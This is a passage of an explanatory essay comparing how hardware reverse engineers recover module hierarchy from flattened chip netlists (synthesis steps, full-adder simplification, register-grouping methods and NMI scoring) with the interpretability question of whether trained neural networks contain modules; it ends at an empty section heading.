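# Designed hierarchy in chips and the search for modules in trained neural networks

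## Chips, trained networks and the meaning of "module"

Hardware reverse engineering means working out how a finished chip functions without the designers' files. Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research with a similar aim. Its researchers try to explain how the internal numbers of a trained neural network produce the network's behaviour. Both groups face a very large collection of simple, connected elements without labels. Engineers wrote the chip's design as modules inside modules, so a reverse engineer looking for modules knows that the design once had them. How far the comparison between the two fields can go depends partly on whether a trained network has modules even though nobody wrote them into it.

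### From hardware code to a flat netlist

Engineers describe a digital chip in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or VHDL. The code resembles a computer program, but it describes circuits that all exist at once rather than steps to run in order. The basic unit of the code is the module, a named block with declared inputs and outputs, which can contain copies of other modules. For example, a processor module may contain an arithmetic unit, which may contain a simple 32-bit adder made from 32 copies of a one-bit adder. This nesting is the chip's designed hierarchy.

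Gates and flip-flops are at the bottom of the nesting. A logic gate computes an elementary function of its inputs. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. A flip-flop stores one bit and can take a new value at each tick of the chip's clock. Several flip-flops that together hold one value, such as a 32-bit number, form a register. The textbook one-bit adder needs five gates, so the 32-bit adder needs 160.

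Synthesis software translates the hardware code into a netlist, a list of gates, storage elements and the wires that join them. Often it also flattens the design, removing the module boundaries and leaving all gates at one level. The adder's 160 gates are then listed with everything else, under no common name, and the software may have merged some of them with neighbouring logic. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019), which describes an open-source tool for analysing netlists, notes that a flat netlist lacks descriptive labels, module boundaries and module hierarchy. It gives the size of complex netlists as several thousand to billions of gates and connections.

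An analyst who has only the chip must first recover the netlist. This involves dissolving the package, stripping the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope, and using image-processing software to identify the gates and trace the wires. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) survey these methods in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*. They write that the analyst then usually has the whole flattened netlist, but no module hierarchy, no gate or signal names and no record of the synthesis options. People reverse engineer chips to detect counterfeits and malicious circuitry, but also to copy designs or insert malicious circuitry.

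### What engineers set in a neural network, and what training sets

A neural network consists of simple units, the neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result, its activation, goes on to neurons in the next layer. The weights start out random. Training software then runs examples through the network, expresses the error of the outputs as a single number, the loss *L*, and calculates for every weight *w* how a small change would affect that loss. It moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

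*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small step size. This is gradient descent, and the software repeats it a great many times. Nothing in the rule refers to parts or subtasks.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary neurons. Engineers choose how many layers and heads there are and how they connect, but not what a particular head will do. Béna and Goodman (2025) write in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that recent models are modular in that they combine a few types of building block, but that it is not clear that they are modular in function.

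Some division of labour does arise in training. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of image-recognition networks, whose earlier layers come to detect edges and textures while later layers capture more abstract features. The designers arranged the layers in sequence, and training determined what each one would detect. Other researchers also build in routing mechanisms that send different inputs to different sub-networks, but training still largely determines what each sub-network does.

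Superposition, another property of trained networks, complicates any search for parts. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons are *n* numbers, so they form a point in an *n*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. Interpretability researchers think of a feature, meaning a property of the input such as a curve in an image, as a direction of this kind. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, one active feature also looks like slight activity in several others.

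Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in very small networks that had only two dimensions to represent five features. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. This shows that superposition can occur, but the paper is cautious about what carries over to large networks. If superposition does occur there, a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor candidate for a part with one job.

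### The comparison with reverse engineering

The comparison between the two fields comes from Chris Olah's informal essay of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. It compares studying neural networks to reverse engineering a compiled program, which is in the binary form that a machine runs. In this analogy, the network's parameters (chiefly its weights) correspond to the binary, and the architecture corresponds to the processor or virtual machine that executes it. The activations correspond to memory, and a neuron or feature direction corresponds to a variable.

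Olah's argument for taking this seriously concerns the number of possible inputs. Nobody can understand a large program, or a network that processes images or text, by trying them all. A reverse engineer can read the program's code instead, because it is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but each one only describes how an earlier activation affects a later one. An analyst can therefore interpret a parameter only after finding out what those activations stand for.

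Olah concluded from this that interpretation depends on breaking activations down into understandable features, and that modularity may make it easier once it is possible. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but far less so than a program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables.

The netlist version of the comparison replaces the compiled program with a flat graph. Wallat and colleagues treat a netlist as a graph whose nodes are gates and whose edges are connections. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same treatment of neural networks, with neurons as nodes and their connections as edges. This version gives Olah's comparison a close physical likeness, because netlists and neural networks both consist of many simple elements wired together, with no names and no marks to show where one part ends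 and another begins. It also makes the missing hierarchy, which Olah ranked second to the missing variables, the main thing the analyst has to recover.

The graphs do differ in whether the presence of a connection carries information, and this affects every later measurement. A wire in a netlist is either there or not, but in a fully connected layer of a neural network every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so an analyst has to go by the size of the weights.

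### Three meanings of "module"

The word "module" can refer to a unit that somebody wrote when designing a chip. Whether a module in this sense existed is a historical fact, determined by the source code. No measurement of the finished chip can overturn that fact, though synthesis may have left little trace of the module.

A structural module is a group of elements connected more densely to each other than to the rest of the system. Herbert Simon gave the classic account of such groups in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He defined a hierarchy as a system of interrelated subsystems, each of which is itself hierarchic, down to some lowest level. He called many hierarchies "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions among their subsystems are "weak, but not negligible".

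Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room nearly even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ from each other. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Over short periods each room behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough. In Simon's made-up table of heat flows, neighbouring cubicles in the same room exchange heat at a rate of 100, and cubicles on either side of a room wall at a rate of 1 or 2.

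Network scientists measure this kind of grouping with a score called *Q*. It is the share of all connection strength that falls inside the groups, minus the share expected by chance under a null model (a randomized comparison network), so a grouping no better than chance scores zero. In Simon's table, with the rooms as groups, about 98 per cent of the coupling lies inside rooms, compared with an expected 36 per cent, which gives a *Q* of roughly 0.62.

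Researchers can disagree about how much near-decomposability allows an analyst to ignore. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, called the assumption "a little optimistic". He argued that the connections that cut across the hierarchy are non-linear, so their effects are difficult to predict in general. The objection has some force for neural networks, where a weak connection may still carry something essential. Simon conceded that complex systems without a hierarchy might exist and that people might be largely unable to understand them.

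A functional module is a part that carries out one subtask and that an experimenter can disable without harming the others. Béna and Goodman, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, also describe modules as responding only to particular types of input and having restricted access to information elsewhere in the system. The most direct test is to damage a part and see which tasks suffer. Neurologists look for a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only task A and removing part B harms only task B. Nineteenth-century evidence on language showed this pattern: some patients could understand speech but hardly produce it, others spoke fluently but could not understand speech, and the two groups had injuries in different regions of the brain. Showing only that removing part A harms task A and not task B is not enough, because task A might be more fragile and suffer first from any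 damage. Double dissociations also need controls. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that they, like other single-lesion experiments, can be biased or insufficient to establish a cause.

A functional module need not be a set of neurons. In a layer with two neurons whose activations are *h*₁ and *h*₂, task A might use only their sum and task B only their difference. Both neurons would then respond during both tasks, and deleting either neuron would damage both tasks. Deleting the sum while keeping the difference would damage only task A. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) build on this possibility in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They look for subspace modules, which are functional modules made of directions in a layer's activity. Each direction may involve many neurons. They distinguish this idea from superposition, which describes how features share the available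 dimensions. Modularity concerns whether an experimenter can disable one computation without damaging another. Features may be spread over every neuron whether or not this is possible.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the relationship between structural and functional modules "not clear" and regard the definition of modularity as an open problem. They also give a reason to expect a mismatch. Different functions often have to share information, so strict boundaries in the wiring could do harm. Knowing what an object is, for example, helps to locate it. Béna and Goodman tested the link in small networks with two densely wired halves, and found only weak specialization even where *Q* exceeded 0.4, when its maximum in this set-up is 0.5. Their formula is *Q* = (1 − *p*)/[2(1 + *p*)], where *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the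 halves that are present, so a *Q* above 0.4 means that fewer than one in nine were present.

The three meanings of "module" can apply to different parts of the same system, as an invented firm shows. Its organization chart has two departments, sales and accounts, which are modules by design. Each has staff in both Leeds and York. A log of calls and messages shows dense traffic within each city and little between them, whatever the department, so the two offices are the structural modules. A clerk in Leeds prepares the monthly payroll and a manager in York approves it, and the two exchange one message a month. If both are ill, nobody gets paid but orders go out as usual. If the dispatch staff, who also work in both cities, are ill, orders stop but the payroll runs. This is a double dissociation between two groups, neither of which is a department or an office. Simon made a milder version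 of this point about real organizations, where the formal hierarchy "exists only on paper" and a chart of who talks to whom reveals the working groups.

### The question for trained networks

A netlist comes from a designed hierarchy, even if flattening has erased the boundaries. A trained network has a designed architecture, but nobody designed the division of labour within it. The network may still have a latent hierarchy, meaning that its parts are nested even though nothing in its description labels the nesting. The question is therefore whether its neurons, or directions in their activity, form structural modules, functional modules or both, and whether smaller modules nest inside larger ones. A layered architecture does not answer this question, because subtasks could be arranged in any way within and across the layers.

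Researchers who test a recovery method on a chip can compare the groups it finds with the modules in the source code, but no such reference exists for a trained network. They have to test claims about the network's structure by comparing it with a null model, and claims about function by removing the proposed part and observing what happens.

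## How synthesis removes a hierarchy, and what it leaves

A chip's source code records which modules the designers wrote, but those modules may no longer exist in the netlist. Some synthesis steps discard only the modules' names, while others eliminate the original parts by rewriting the logic on both sides of a module boundary.

### The steps of synthesis

Synthesis begins with elaboration, in which the software works out which modules the design contains. *Working with hierarchy*, in YosysHQ's documentation, describes this step for the open-source synthesis tool Yosys. Yosys starts from a top module, fills in parameters such as the width of an adder, expands arrays of copies into individual copies and discards modules that the top module never uses. All the module boundaries stay in place. If several modules use the same adder module, Yosys normally keeps one shared description of it, but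 it can make a separate copy for each use. Design Compiler, a commercial tool, makes these copies automatically, according to Synopsys' *Design Compiler Optimization Reference Manual* (2009). With separate copies, two uses of the same module can end up with different gates.

Flattening then removes the boundaries, which changes very little on its own. *RapidStream IR* (2024) describes software for restructuring designs for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose logic users configure after manufacture. The software's flattening step only merges existing wires and submodules, so the design keeps its properties. The names can also remain in the flattened design, though not in the manufactured chip. Yosys joins the names of the levels with dots, so a gate might be named *cpu.alu.adder.bit0.xor1*, which gives its full position in the hierarchy.

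Constant propagation simplifies logic by using signals that never change. If a module's input port always receives a 1, the tool can simplify the logic behind that port. Synopsys calls this one form of "boundary optimization". The tool can also pass on the information that a port is unconnected or that two signals are always equal or opposite, and it can move inverters across the boundary. The module keeps its ports, but their meaning may change. When Design Compiler inverts the signal at a port, for example, it adds "_BAR" to the port's name. YosysHQ's *Optimization passes* notes that this kind of optimization changes the meaning of the ports on every module except the top one.

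The tool also looks for logic that it can share. If several gates have the same type and the same inputs, Yosys keeps only one. In a flattened design, two such gates may have come from different modules, so the remaining gate belongs to both. Larger units can be shared too. If a design never uses the results of two adders at the same time, the tool may keep one adder and put a multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, in front of it. Design Compiler also finds repeated subfunctions and builds each of them once, which creates parts that no designer wrote. Sometimes it duplicates gates instead, because a gate that drives too many others is slow.

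Registers can merge in a similar way. Yosys can detect flip-flops that always hold the same value and keep only one of them. It can also substitute a constant for a flip-flop whose value never changes. If two modules each store a copy of the same mode setting, merging leaves a single copy that serves both. An analyst then cannot assign that copy to one module without taking it from the other.

Retiming moves flip-flops across the surrounding gates. The slowest path between two flip-flops limits the clock speed, so the tool shifts some logic from a slow path to a faster neighbouring one. For example, if an AND gate's output goes into a flip-flop, the tool can replace that flip-flop with two, one on each input of the gate. The circuit behaves as before, but no flip-flop now stores the result that the designer chose to store. If the original flip-flop marked the end of a module, some of the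 module's logic now lies after the new flip-flops.

In the mapping step, the tool selects components from the manufacturer's library. One component may replace several simple gates, including gates from different modules. On an FPGA, most of the components are lookup tables, small memories that hold the output for every combination of a few inputs. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (Narayanan, Nathamuni Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit that adds or subtracts, depending on a control signal. On other chips, multiplexers at the unit's inputs or outputs select the operation. On an FPGA, the tool merges the multiplexers into the lookup tables, and there may be no separate adder and subtractor to find.

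Real tools do not run these steps once in a fixed order. Yosys repeats its simple optimizations until the design stops changing. In a full run, Design Compiler removes the existing gate structure and builds a new one. It accepts a change that lowers one cost without raising a more important one. The costs cover electrical limits, delay, power and area. Neither these costs nor the loss in neural network training includes a term for modules, but synthesis, unlike training, starts from a circuit that has them.

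### What engineers gain by dissolving boundaries

Engineers let the tool dissolve boundaries because the resulting circuits are usually smaller or faster. *Obfuscating the Hierarchy of a Digital IP* (2022) states that ungrouping, another word for flattening, typically saves area and improves timing. Intel (2018) tells users of its FPGA software that optimizing across boundaries can reduce area, and AMD's *Turn Off Cross-Boundary Optimization* (2025) says that forbidding it can make a design occupy more of the chip. Neither company gives a figure. The gain must depend heavily on the design, since the tool can simplify little when a module's ports carry no constants and its logic overlaps with nothing outside.

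*Exploring and optimizing the Vivado Flow on large FPGA designs* (2026) directly compares settings in Vivado, AMD's design software. Combining flattening of the whole design with retiming gave the best timing, which the paper attributes to the greater freedom to optimize across boundaries. This result does not show how much flattening contributed by itself. The combination also made the software take longer to run, and retiming can increase the number of flip-flops.

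Engineers often flatten only part of a design. Yosys can keep the boundaries of modules above a chosen size, which shortens the run but loses some quality. Synopsys recommends ungrouping small blocks to save area, but advises against ungrouping regular structures such as adders. Intel mentions that preserved boundaries can help with verification. Reverse engineers usually have no record of these choices, as Fyrbiak and colleagues pointed out, so they don't know in advance which modules the tool left intact.

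Designers can also choose synthesis settings to hide the hierarchy. *Obfuscating the Hierarchy of a Digital IP* proposes combining ungrouping, retiming and other ordinary optimizations to remove obvious regularity from a netlist, which requires no change to the source code.

### A full adder with one fixed input

The one-bit adder with five gates shows how a part can disappear. Engineers call it a full adder, because it adds three bits: *a*, *b* and a carry *c* from the previous position. It consists of two half adders and an OR gate. A half adder adds two bits. It uses an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, for the sum and an AND gate for the carry. The first half adder computes

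*s*₁ = *a* XOR *b*  and  *c*₁ = *a* AND *b*

The second adds the incoming carry:

sum = *s*₁ XOR *c*  and  *c*₂ = *s*₁ AND *c*

The OR gate then combines the two carries:

carry = *c*₁ OR *c*₂

Now suppose that the surrounding design always sets *c* to 1. If the tool cannot optimize across module boundaries, all five gates remain, although two of them have a constant input. If it dissolves the boundaries, it can simplify the formulas. XOR with 1 inverts a bit, so the sum becomes *a* XNOR *b*, which is 1 when the inputs are equal. AND with 1 changes nothing, so *c*₂ is the same as *s*₁. The carry is therefore (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* XOR *b*), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 or exactly one of them is, so a single OR gate can compute it. The table shows that both results hold for all four combinations of *a* and *b*.

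| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* + 1 | carry | sum | *a* OR *b* | *a* XNOR *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Synthesis has replaced five gates with two. A half adder needs an XOR gate and an AND gate, and this circuit contains neither, so both half adders are gone.

Modules can change even when the tool keeps their boundaries. According to Synopsys, Design Compiler passes constants down into modules even if the user has not enabled boundary optimization. The second half adder then shrinks to an inverter and a plain wire, and the first is unchanged. The intermediate result has four gates: an XOR, an AND, an inverter and an OR. To reduce these to two, the tool has to use the fact that both inputs of the OR gate come from the same *a* and *b*, which requires information from inside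 the first half adder.

A carry input fixed at 1 is common in real designs. To subtract *b* from *a*, a circuit inverts every bit of *b* and adds 1 through the carry input of the lowest bit. Narayanan and colleagues describe this arrangement in FPGAs, where dedicated carry hardware preserves it. In a 32-bit subtractor made of ordinary gates, the lowest full adder can shrink from five gates to two while the other 31 stay the same. Not counting the inverters on *b*, the total falls from 160 gates to 157.

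A constant can also transform a whole module. Synopsys gives the example of an adder with one input fixed at 1, which Design Compiler turns into an incrementer, a circuit that only adds one. In the 160-gate adder, this would mean setting the lowest bit of *b* to 1 and its other 31 bits to 0, with no incoming carry. The lowest position would become an inverter and a wire, and each of the other 31 would become a half adder, for a total of 63 gates. An analyst could still recognize this regular row of parts, but would correctly identify it as an incrementer, even though it is labeled "adder" in the source code.

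### Why one netlist can have several hierarchies

Another designer, who isn't thinking about addition at all, might write a module to compare warning signals from two sensors. Its output "equal" is 1 when the signals agree, and its output "either" is 1 when at least one sensor gives a warning. Synthesis produces an XNOR gate and an OR gate, the same circuit as before.

Both source designs lead to the same netlist, so no analysis of these two gates can reveal which designer wrote them, even with a better algorithm or more computing power. The surrounding circuit may still provide a clue. If the output of the OR gate feeds the first of 31 full adders in a row, the two gates are almost certainly the lowest position of an adder or subtractor, but this conclusion relies on knowing what designers usually build.

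The hierarchy can also be ambiguous when synthesis has not simplified anything. A row of 32 full adders might come from a module with 32 one-bit parts, from eight four-bit modules, or from one 20-bit and one 12-bit module. The designer could have put a boundary, or not, at each of the 31 gaps between neighbouring adders, which makes 2³¹ possible groupings, or more than two billion. All of them flatten to the same 160 gates, so an analyst can identify each full adder and still not know how the designer grouped them.

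A search can also find a module that nobody wrote. *Digital Circuit Reverse Engineering Using Macro block mapping Methods* (Chang, 2020) discusses an XOR gate made of simpler gates, one of which computes *a* AND *b*. A program that searches for half adders will find both of the outputs it needs, XOR and AND, even though the designer only wanted the XOR. Chang therefore requires that each output of a proposed module feed at least one gate outside it. This rule correctly rejects the half adder in Chang's example, but it can fail if the synthesis tool reuses the inner AND gate for an unrelated purpose elsewhere. The proposed half adder then meets the requirement and works as a half adder, although none appears in the source code.

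The same source code can also produce many netlists. Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) reverse engineered an FPGA from an iPhone 7. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, they report that similar operations in the source code can look vastly different at the gate level. The result depends on the available components, the timing and area limits, and the optimization strategy.

A chip's latent hierarchy can therefore differ from its designed hierarchy. This weakens the contrast with trained networks, because when a method scores badly against the source code, it may have missed a module, or the module may no longer exist. Explanations of neural networks can be ambiguous in a similar way.

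### What usually survives

Reverse engineers still find much structure in netlists. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the clues they use. Most of these clues survive because the circuit needs them to work or because of how chips are physically built.

Registers are the most useful landmarks. The simplifications in the full-adder example work on logic whose output depends only on its present inputs. A flip-flop's output depends on an earlier clock tick, so these simplifications normally stop there. Intel therefore recommends placing registers at the boundaries between separately compiled parts of a design, which leaves little logic to optimize across those boundaries. Narayanan and colleagues treat flip-flops as likely boundaries when they search for arithmetic operations. Tools can still merge or retime registers,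 however. Design Compiler can also change the bit pattern that represents each state of a finite state machine, a circuit that moves through a set of states and controls other parts of the chip.

Analysts group flip-flops into registers by looking for shared control signals. A register that loads a 32-bit number has to load all 32 bits on the same clock tick, so its flip-flops typically respond to the same enable signal. Karadağ and colleagues add that the bits of one register usually connect to the same neighbouring registers, which helps distinguish registers that share an enable signal. Duplicated gates can make flip-flops from one register appear to have different control signals. Klix and colleagues removed 353 duplicate gates from their netlist, partly for this reason.

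Repeated bit slices survive because many operations treat every bit of a number the same way. The logic feeding bit 7 then resembles the logic feeding bit 8, and a program can compare the two. The resemblance can fail at the ends of a number, as it does at the lowest bit of the subtractor. Control logic is usually less regular, and some methods find it by looking for flip-flops whose surrounding logic is unlike that of the others.

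Addition also leaves a carry chain, in which each position passes a carry to the next. FPGAs have special hardware for this because it is faster than ordinary lookup tables, and synthesis tools routinely use it. Narayanan and colleagues find a chain by starting at a carry block whose carry input is tied to 0 and following the carry outputs from block to block to the end of the chain. The chain also gives the order of the bits, which the netlist does not otherwise record. On chips without such hardware, analysts can look for the XOR patterns of half adders, but this is less reliable because constants can remove half adders.

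The chip's physical layout provides some evidence that the list of connections lacks. Placement software puts related gates near each other, because long wires are slow and take up space. An analyst who has photographed a chip knows where each gate is and can use distance as a clue to which gates belong together.

Several methods that Karadağ and colleagues survey also assume that gates are more densely connected within a module than across its boundary, which amounts to assuming that designed modules are structural modules. This is plausible for a processor core or an encryption unit, which does much of its computation internally and communicates through a limited number of ports. It makes little sense for a half adder, because its XOR and AND gates share their inputs but no wire runs from one gate to the other.

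### Lost labels and lost parts

A module has lost only its label if some group of gates in the netlist still has the module's inputs and outputs and computes its function. This is true of every module when the design has only been flattened. Anyone who knows which gates belong together can then easily restore the boundaries. *RapidStream IR* includes a step that groups parts of a flat design into a hierarchy, and Yosys has a similar command, which YosysHQ recommends for reverse engineering. In both cases, someone has to specify the groups.

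A module has lost its parts if no such group exists, as with the half adders in the two-gate circuit. The full adder around them is harder to classify, because it still has correct sum and carry outputs but can no longer add three arbitrary bits. One might say that a specialized version of it has survived. Chang names Boolean simplification and mapping as the steps that may destroy module boundaries, and the earlier examples suggest that retiming and merging registers may do so too.

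Mapping often hides components that can still be recovered. Klix and colleagues studied an iPhone chip that controls the vibrations imitating a button press. Its netlist had 5,046 components, including 3,241 lookup tables and 1,342 flip-flops. By examining the function stored in each table, the researchers extracted 1,619 multiplexers and 1,161 simple gates. The multiplexers had not appeared as separate components in the netlist, and recovering them made the data paths easier to follow.

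The control logic was much harder to separate. A common method is to look for groups of components in which a signal can travel from any member to any other, on the assumption that each finite state machine forms its own loop. In this netlist, one such group had more than 5,000 members, and almost all of the others had three or fewer. The state machines were so interwoven that Klix and colleagues often could not separate them by hand either. They list the merging of state machines as a known effect of synthesis, but without Apple's source code, they could not check whether the synthesis tool had merged separate machines or the designers had interwoven the control logic themselves.

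## What recovery experiments on designed chips achieve

Most reverse engineers, like Klix and colleagues, have no source code to check their results against. To measure how well a recovery method works, researchers therefore start with a design whose source code is public. They synthesize it into a flat netlist, run the method and compare the groups it finds with those in the source code. Most published scores are for registers, because registers usually survive synthesis and their flip-flops can keep their original names in a test netlist. The researchers withhold these names from the method and use them afterwards to score its results.

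### Scoring a recovered grouping

Suppose a chip has eight flip-flops, which form two four-bit words in the source code. A word is a multi-bit value, such as the number in a register. A recovery program sorts the flip-flops into its own groups. Researchers usually compare these groups with the words in the source code using two scores, purity and normalized mutual information (NMI).

To calculate purity, they count the flip-flops in each recovered group that come from the group's most common word, add up these counts and divide by the total number of flip-flops. If the program puts all eight flip-flops into one group, only four come from the most common word, so the purity is 4/8, or 0.5. If it puts every flip-flop in its own group, the purity is a perfect 1, even though the program has recovered no words.

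NMI penalizes both mistakes. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain one is about which group a randomly chosen flip-flop belongs to. If a grouping *G* divides *N* flip-flops into groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

*H*(*G*) = −Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) log₂(*n*ᵢ/*N*)

The reference grouping *T* has two words of equal size, so *H*(*T*) is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits that the recovered grouping *P* reveals about *T*. The score is then

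NMI = 2*I* / [*H*(*T*) + *H*(*P*)]

| Recovered grouping | *H*(*P*) | *I* | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two correct words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One group of eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Eight groups of one | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two groups of four, with one flip-flop from each word exchanged | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The single group gives no information about the words, so its NMI is 0. The eight groups of one determine the words completely, but *H*(*P*) is 3 bits because there are so many groups, so the NMI is 2/(1 + 3), or 0.5. In the last row, the program has put six of the eight flip-flops in the right place, but its NMI is only 0.19, lower than the 0.5 for leaving each flip-flop in its own group.

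The score of the trivial grouping also rises with the number of words. If a chip has 64 four-bit words, *H*(*T*) is 6 bits and the entropy of 256 groups of one is 8 bits, which gives an NMI of 12/14, or about 0.86. An NMI of 0.8 can therefore be a good result on one chip and worse than the trivial grouping on another. The trivial grouping serves as a baseline, much like a null model in the search for structural modules in a network.

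### Grouping flip-flops by the logic that feeds them

Meade, Shamsi and colleagues (2018), in *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering*, argued that the field should adopt NMI because the measures researchers had been using could mislead. For example, a program that merges words A and B into one group might get credit for finding both words in full, although it has lost the boundary between them.

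Meade and colleagues tested three methods of their own. REWIND picks an ungrouped signal at random, compares the gates that feed it with the gates that feed every other signal, and groups it with the signals whose logic is similar enough. REBUS makes the same comparison but starts from known input words and follows them forward through the circuit, so it has far fewer pairs to compare. REPCA describes each signal by a list of numbers, such as how many gates lie within a few steps of it, condenses the list with principal component analysis, and groups signals whose condensed numbers are close. As a baseline, they grouped flip-flops by their control signals alone.

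The table gives the average NMI of each method on the four test designs. Ranges cover different settings for how many gates back the program looked. The last column is calculated from the entropies that Meade and colleagues report for the reference groupings, assuming they used natural logarithms.

| Design | Flip-flops | Words | Control signals | REWIND | REBUS | REPCA | Every flip-flop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
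| AES encryption core | 6,720 | 405 | 0.19 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| MSP430 processor | 734 | 133 | 0.59 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| MC8051 processor | 578 | 121 | 0.47 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| RSA encryption core | 295 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

REBUS has the best average on three of the four designs, but on those three it scores about the same as a program that never groups anything. It may have found some words while mixing up others, but the averages alone are no evidence that it recovered more than a trivial grouping would. Some individual results were better than the averages. REWIND beat REBUS on both processors with well-chosen settings, but an analyst with an unknown chip has no way to tell which settings those are. REPCA has a similar problem because it works best when the user correctly guesses the number of words.

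The control-signal baseline varies most, from 0.19 on AES to 0.90 on RSA. It finds real registers in the RSA core, a small, simple design that Meade and colleagues suggest has too little repeated structure for the other methods to use. In the AES core, control signals probably can't separate the registers at all. Later researchers tested an AES core with the same number of flip-flops and found that all the flip-flops shared one clock and the same control signals, so grouping by those signals would put nearly everything into one group. Meade and colleagues conclude that the field needs more accurate methods.

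### Following data from register to register

*DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, DANA, that reduces a netlist to a graph of its flip-flops. An arrow connects one flip-flop to another if a signal can travel between them through gates alone. The graph leaves out what those gates compute. The bits of one register usually have the same neighbouring registers, so they have similar positions in the graph.

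DANA starts with each flip-flop in its own group. It then applies nine procedures in different pairs. Some merge groups that have the same predecessors or successors, and others split a group whose members send data to different places. Under every procedure, flip-flops in one group must share their clock and control signals and belong to the same stage, meaning roughly that data reaches them at the same step of its path through the circuit.

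Each combination of procedures produces its own grouping, and DANA holds a vote among the results, favouring groups that occur often. If several have nearly the same number of votes, DANA picks the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight, since data mostly moves through larger registers. It then starts another round from the winning grouping and repeats this until the result stops changing. An analyst can also enter expected register sizes, for instance from a datasheet. Albartus and colleagues stress that users do not have to choose any thresholds. The preference for groups of at least eight is a threshold, but it is the same for every chip.

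The DANA paper tested its method on nine public designs: five encryption or hashing cores, three processors, and OpenTitan, a complete security chip with about 20,000 flip-flops. Each design was synthesized with two tools, Vivado for FPGAs and Synopsys' Design Compiler for ordinary chips, which produced 18 netlists. DANA reached an NMI of at least 0.90 on 13 netlists without hints about register sizes and on 16 with them. Analyzing OpenTitan on a server took less than three minutes without hints and up to about three and a half minutes with them.

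Some of these results are well above what a trivial grouping would achieve. The smallest design, a core for the cipher PRESENT, has about 150 flip-flops, and the two registers that Albartus and colleagues expected to find would account for 144 of them. Putting each flip-flop in its own group would score an NMI of about 0.3, while DANA scored 0.90 or 0.91, depending on the synthesis tool. On the AES core with 6,720 flip-flops, DANA scored 0.86 without hints, and REBUS scored 0.76. These two scores are only roughly comparable, because the two teams may have built their reference groupings differently.

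The scores for the encryption standard DES look poor, with an NMI of 0.84 and a purity of 0.48 for both synthesis tools. Albartus and colleagues defend the result because DANA kept the 16 encryption rounds of their DES core apart and in the correct sequence. Each round has its own 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers, and DANA merged these three registers into one 120-bit group.

The arithmetic supports them. In a simplified DES core consisting only of these 16 rounds, merging the three registers in every round gives a purity of 56/120, or 0.47. The reference grouping has an entropy of 5.53 bits and the merged grouping has 4 bits, all shared with the reference, so the NMI is 8/9.53, or 0.84. These are almost exactly the published scores, so this merging alone can account for nearly all of the loss. A round is a meaningful part of the cipher, one level above the register. NMI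 compares a result with only one level of a hierarchy, so a program scores lower if it finds correct groups at another level. When Albartus and colleagues supplied the expected register sizes, DANA separated the three registers and both scores rose to 0.98.

DANA made the opposite mistake on the Design Compiler netlist of the hash function SHA-3, splitting one large register into a chain of pieces of about 32 bits each. Purity stayed at 0.99 because the pieces contained no flip-flops from other registers, but the NMI was only 0.67. Albartus and colleagues argue that an analyst would still see that the pieces belong together, because the pieces connect only to each other and to the main register. With Vivado, the NMI for the same source code was 0.94, so the choice of synthesis tool affected the score here more than most differences between designs did.

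Both defences are reasonable, but Albartus and colleagues made them knowing the correct groupings. They acknowledge that an analyst with an unknown chip has no quality score. Such an analyst would see 120-bit groups in one chip and 32-bit groups in another, without knowing that the first should be divided and the second joined.

### From registers to modules

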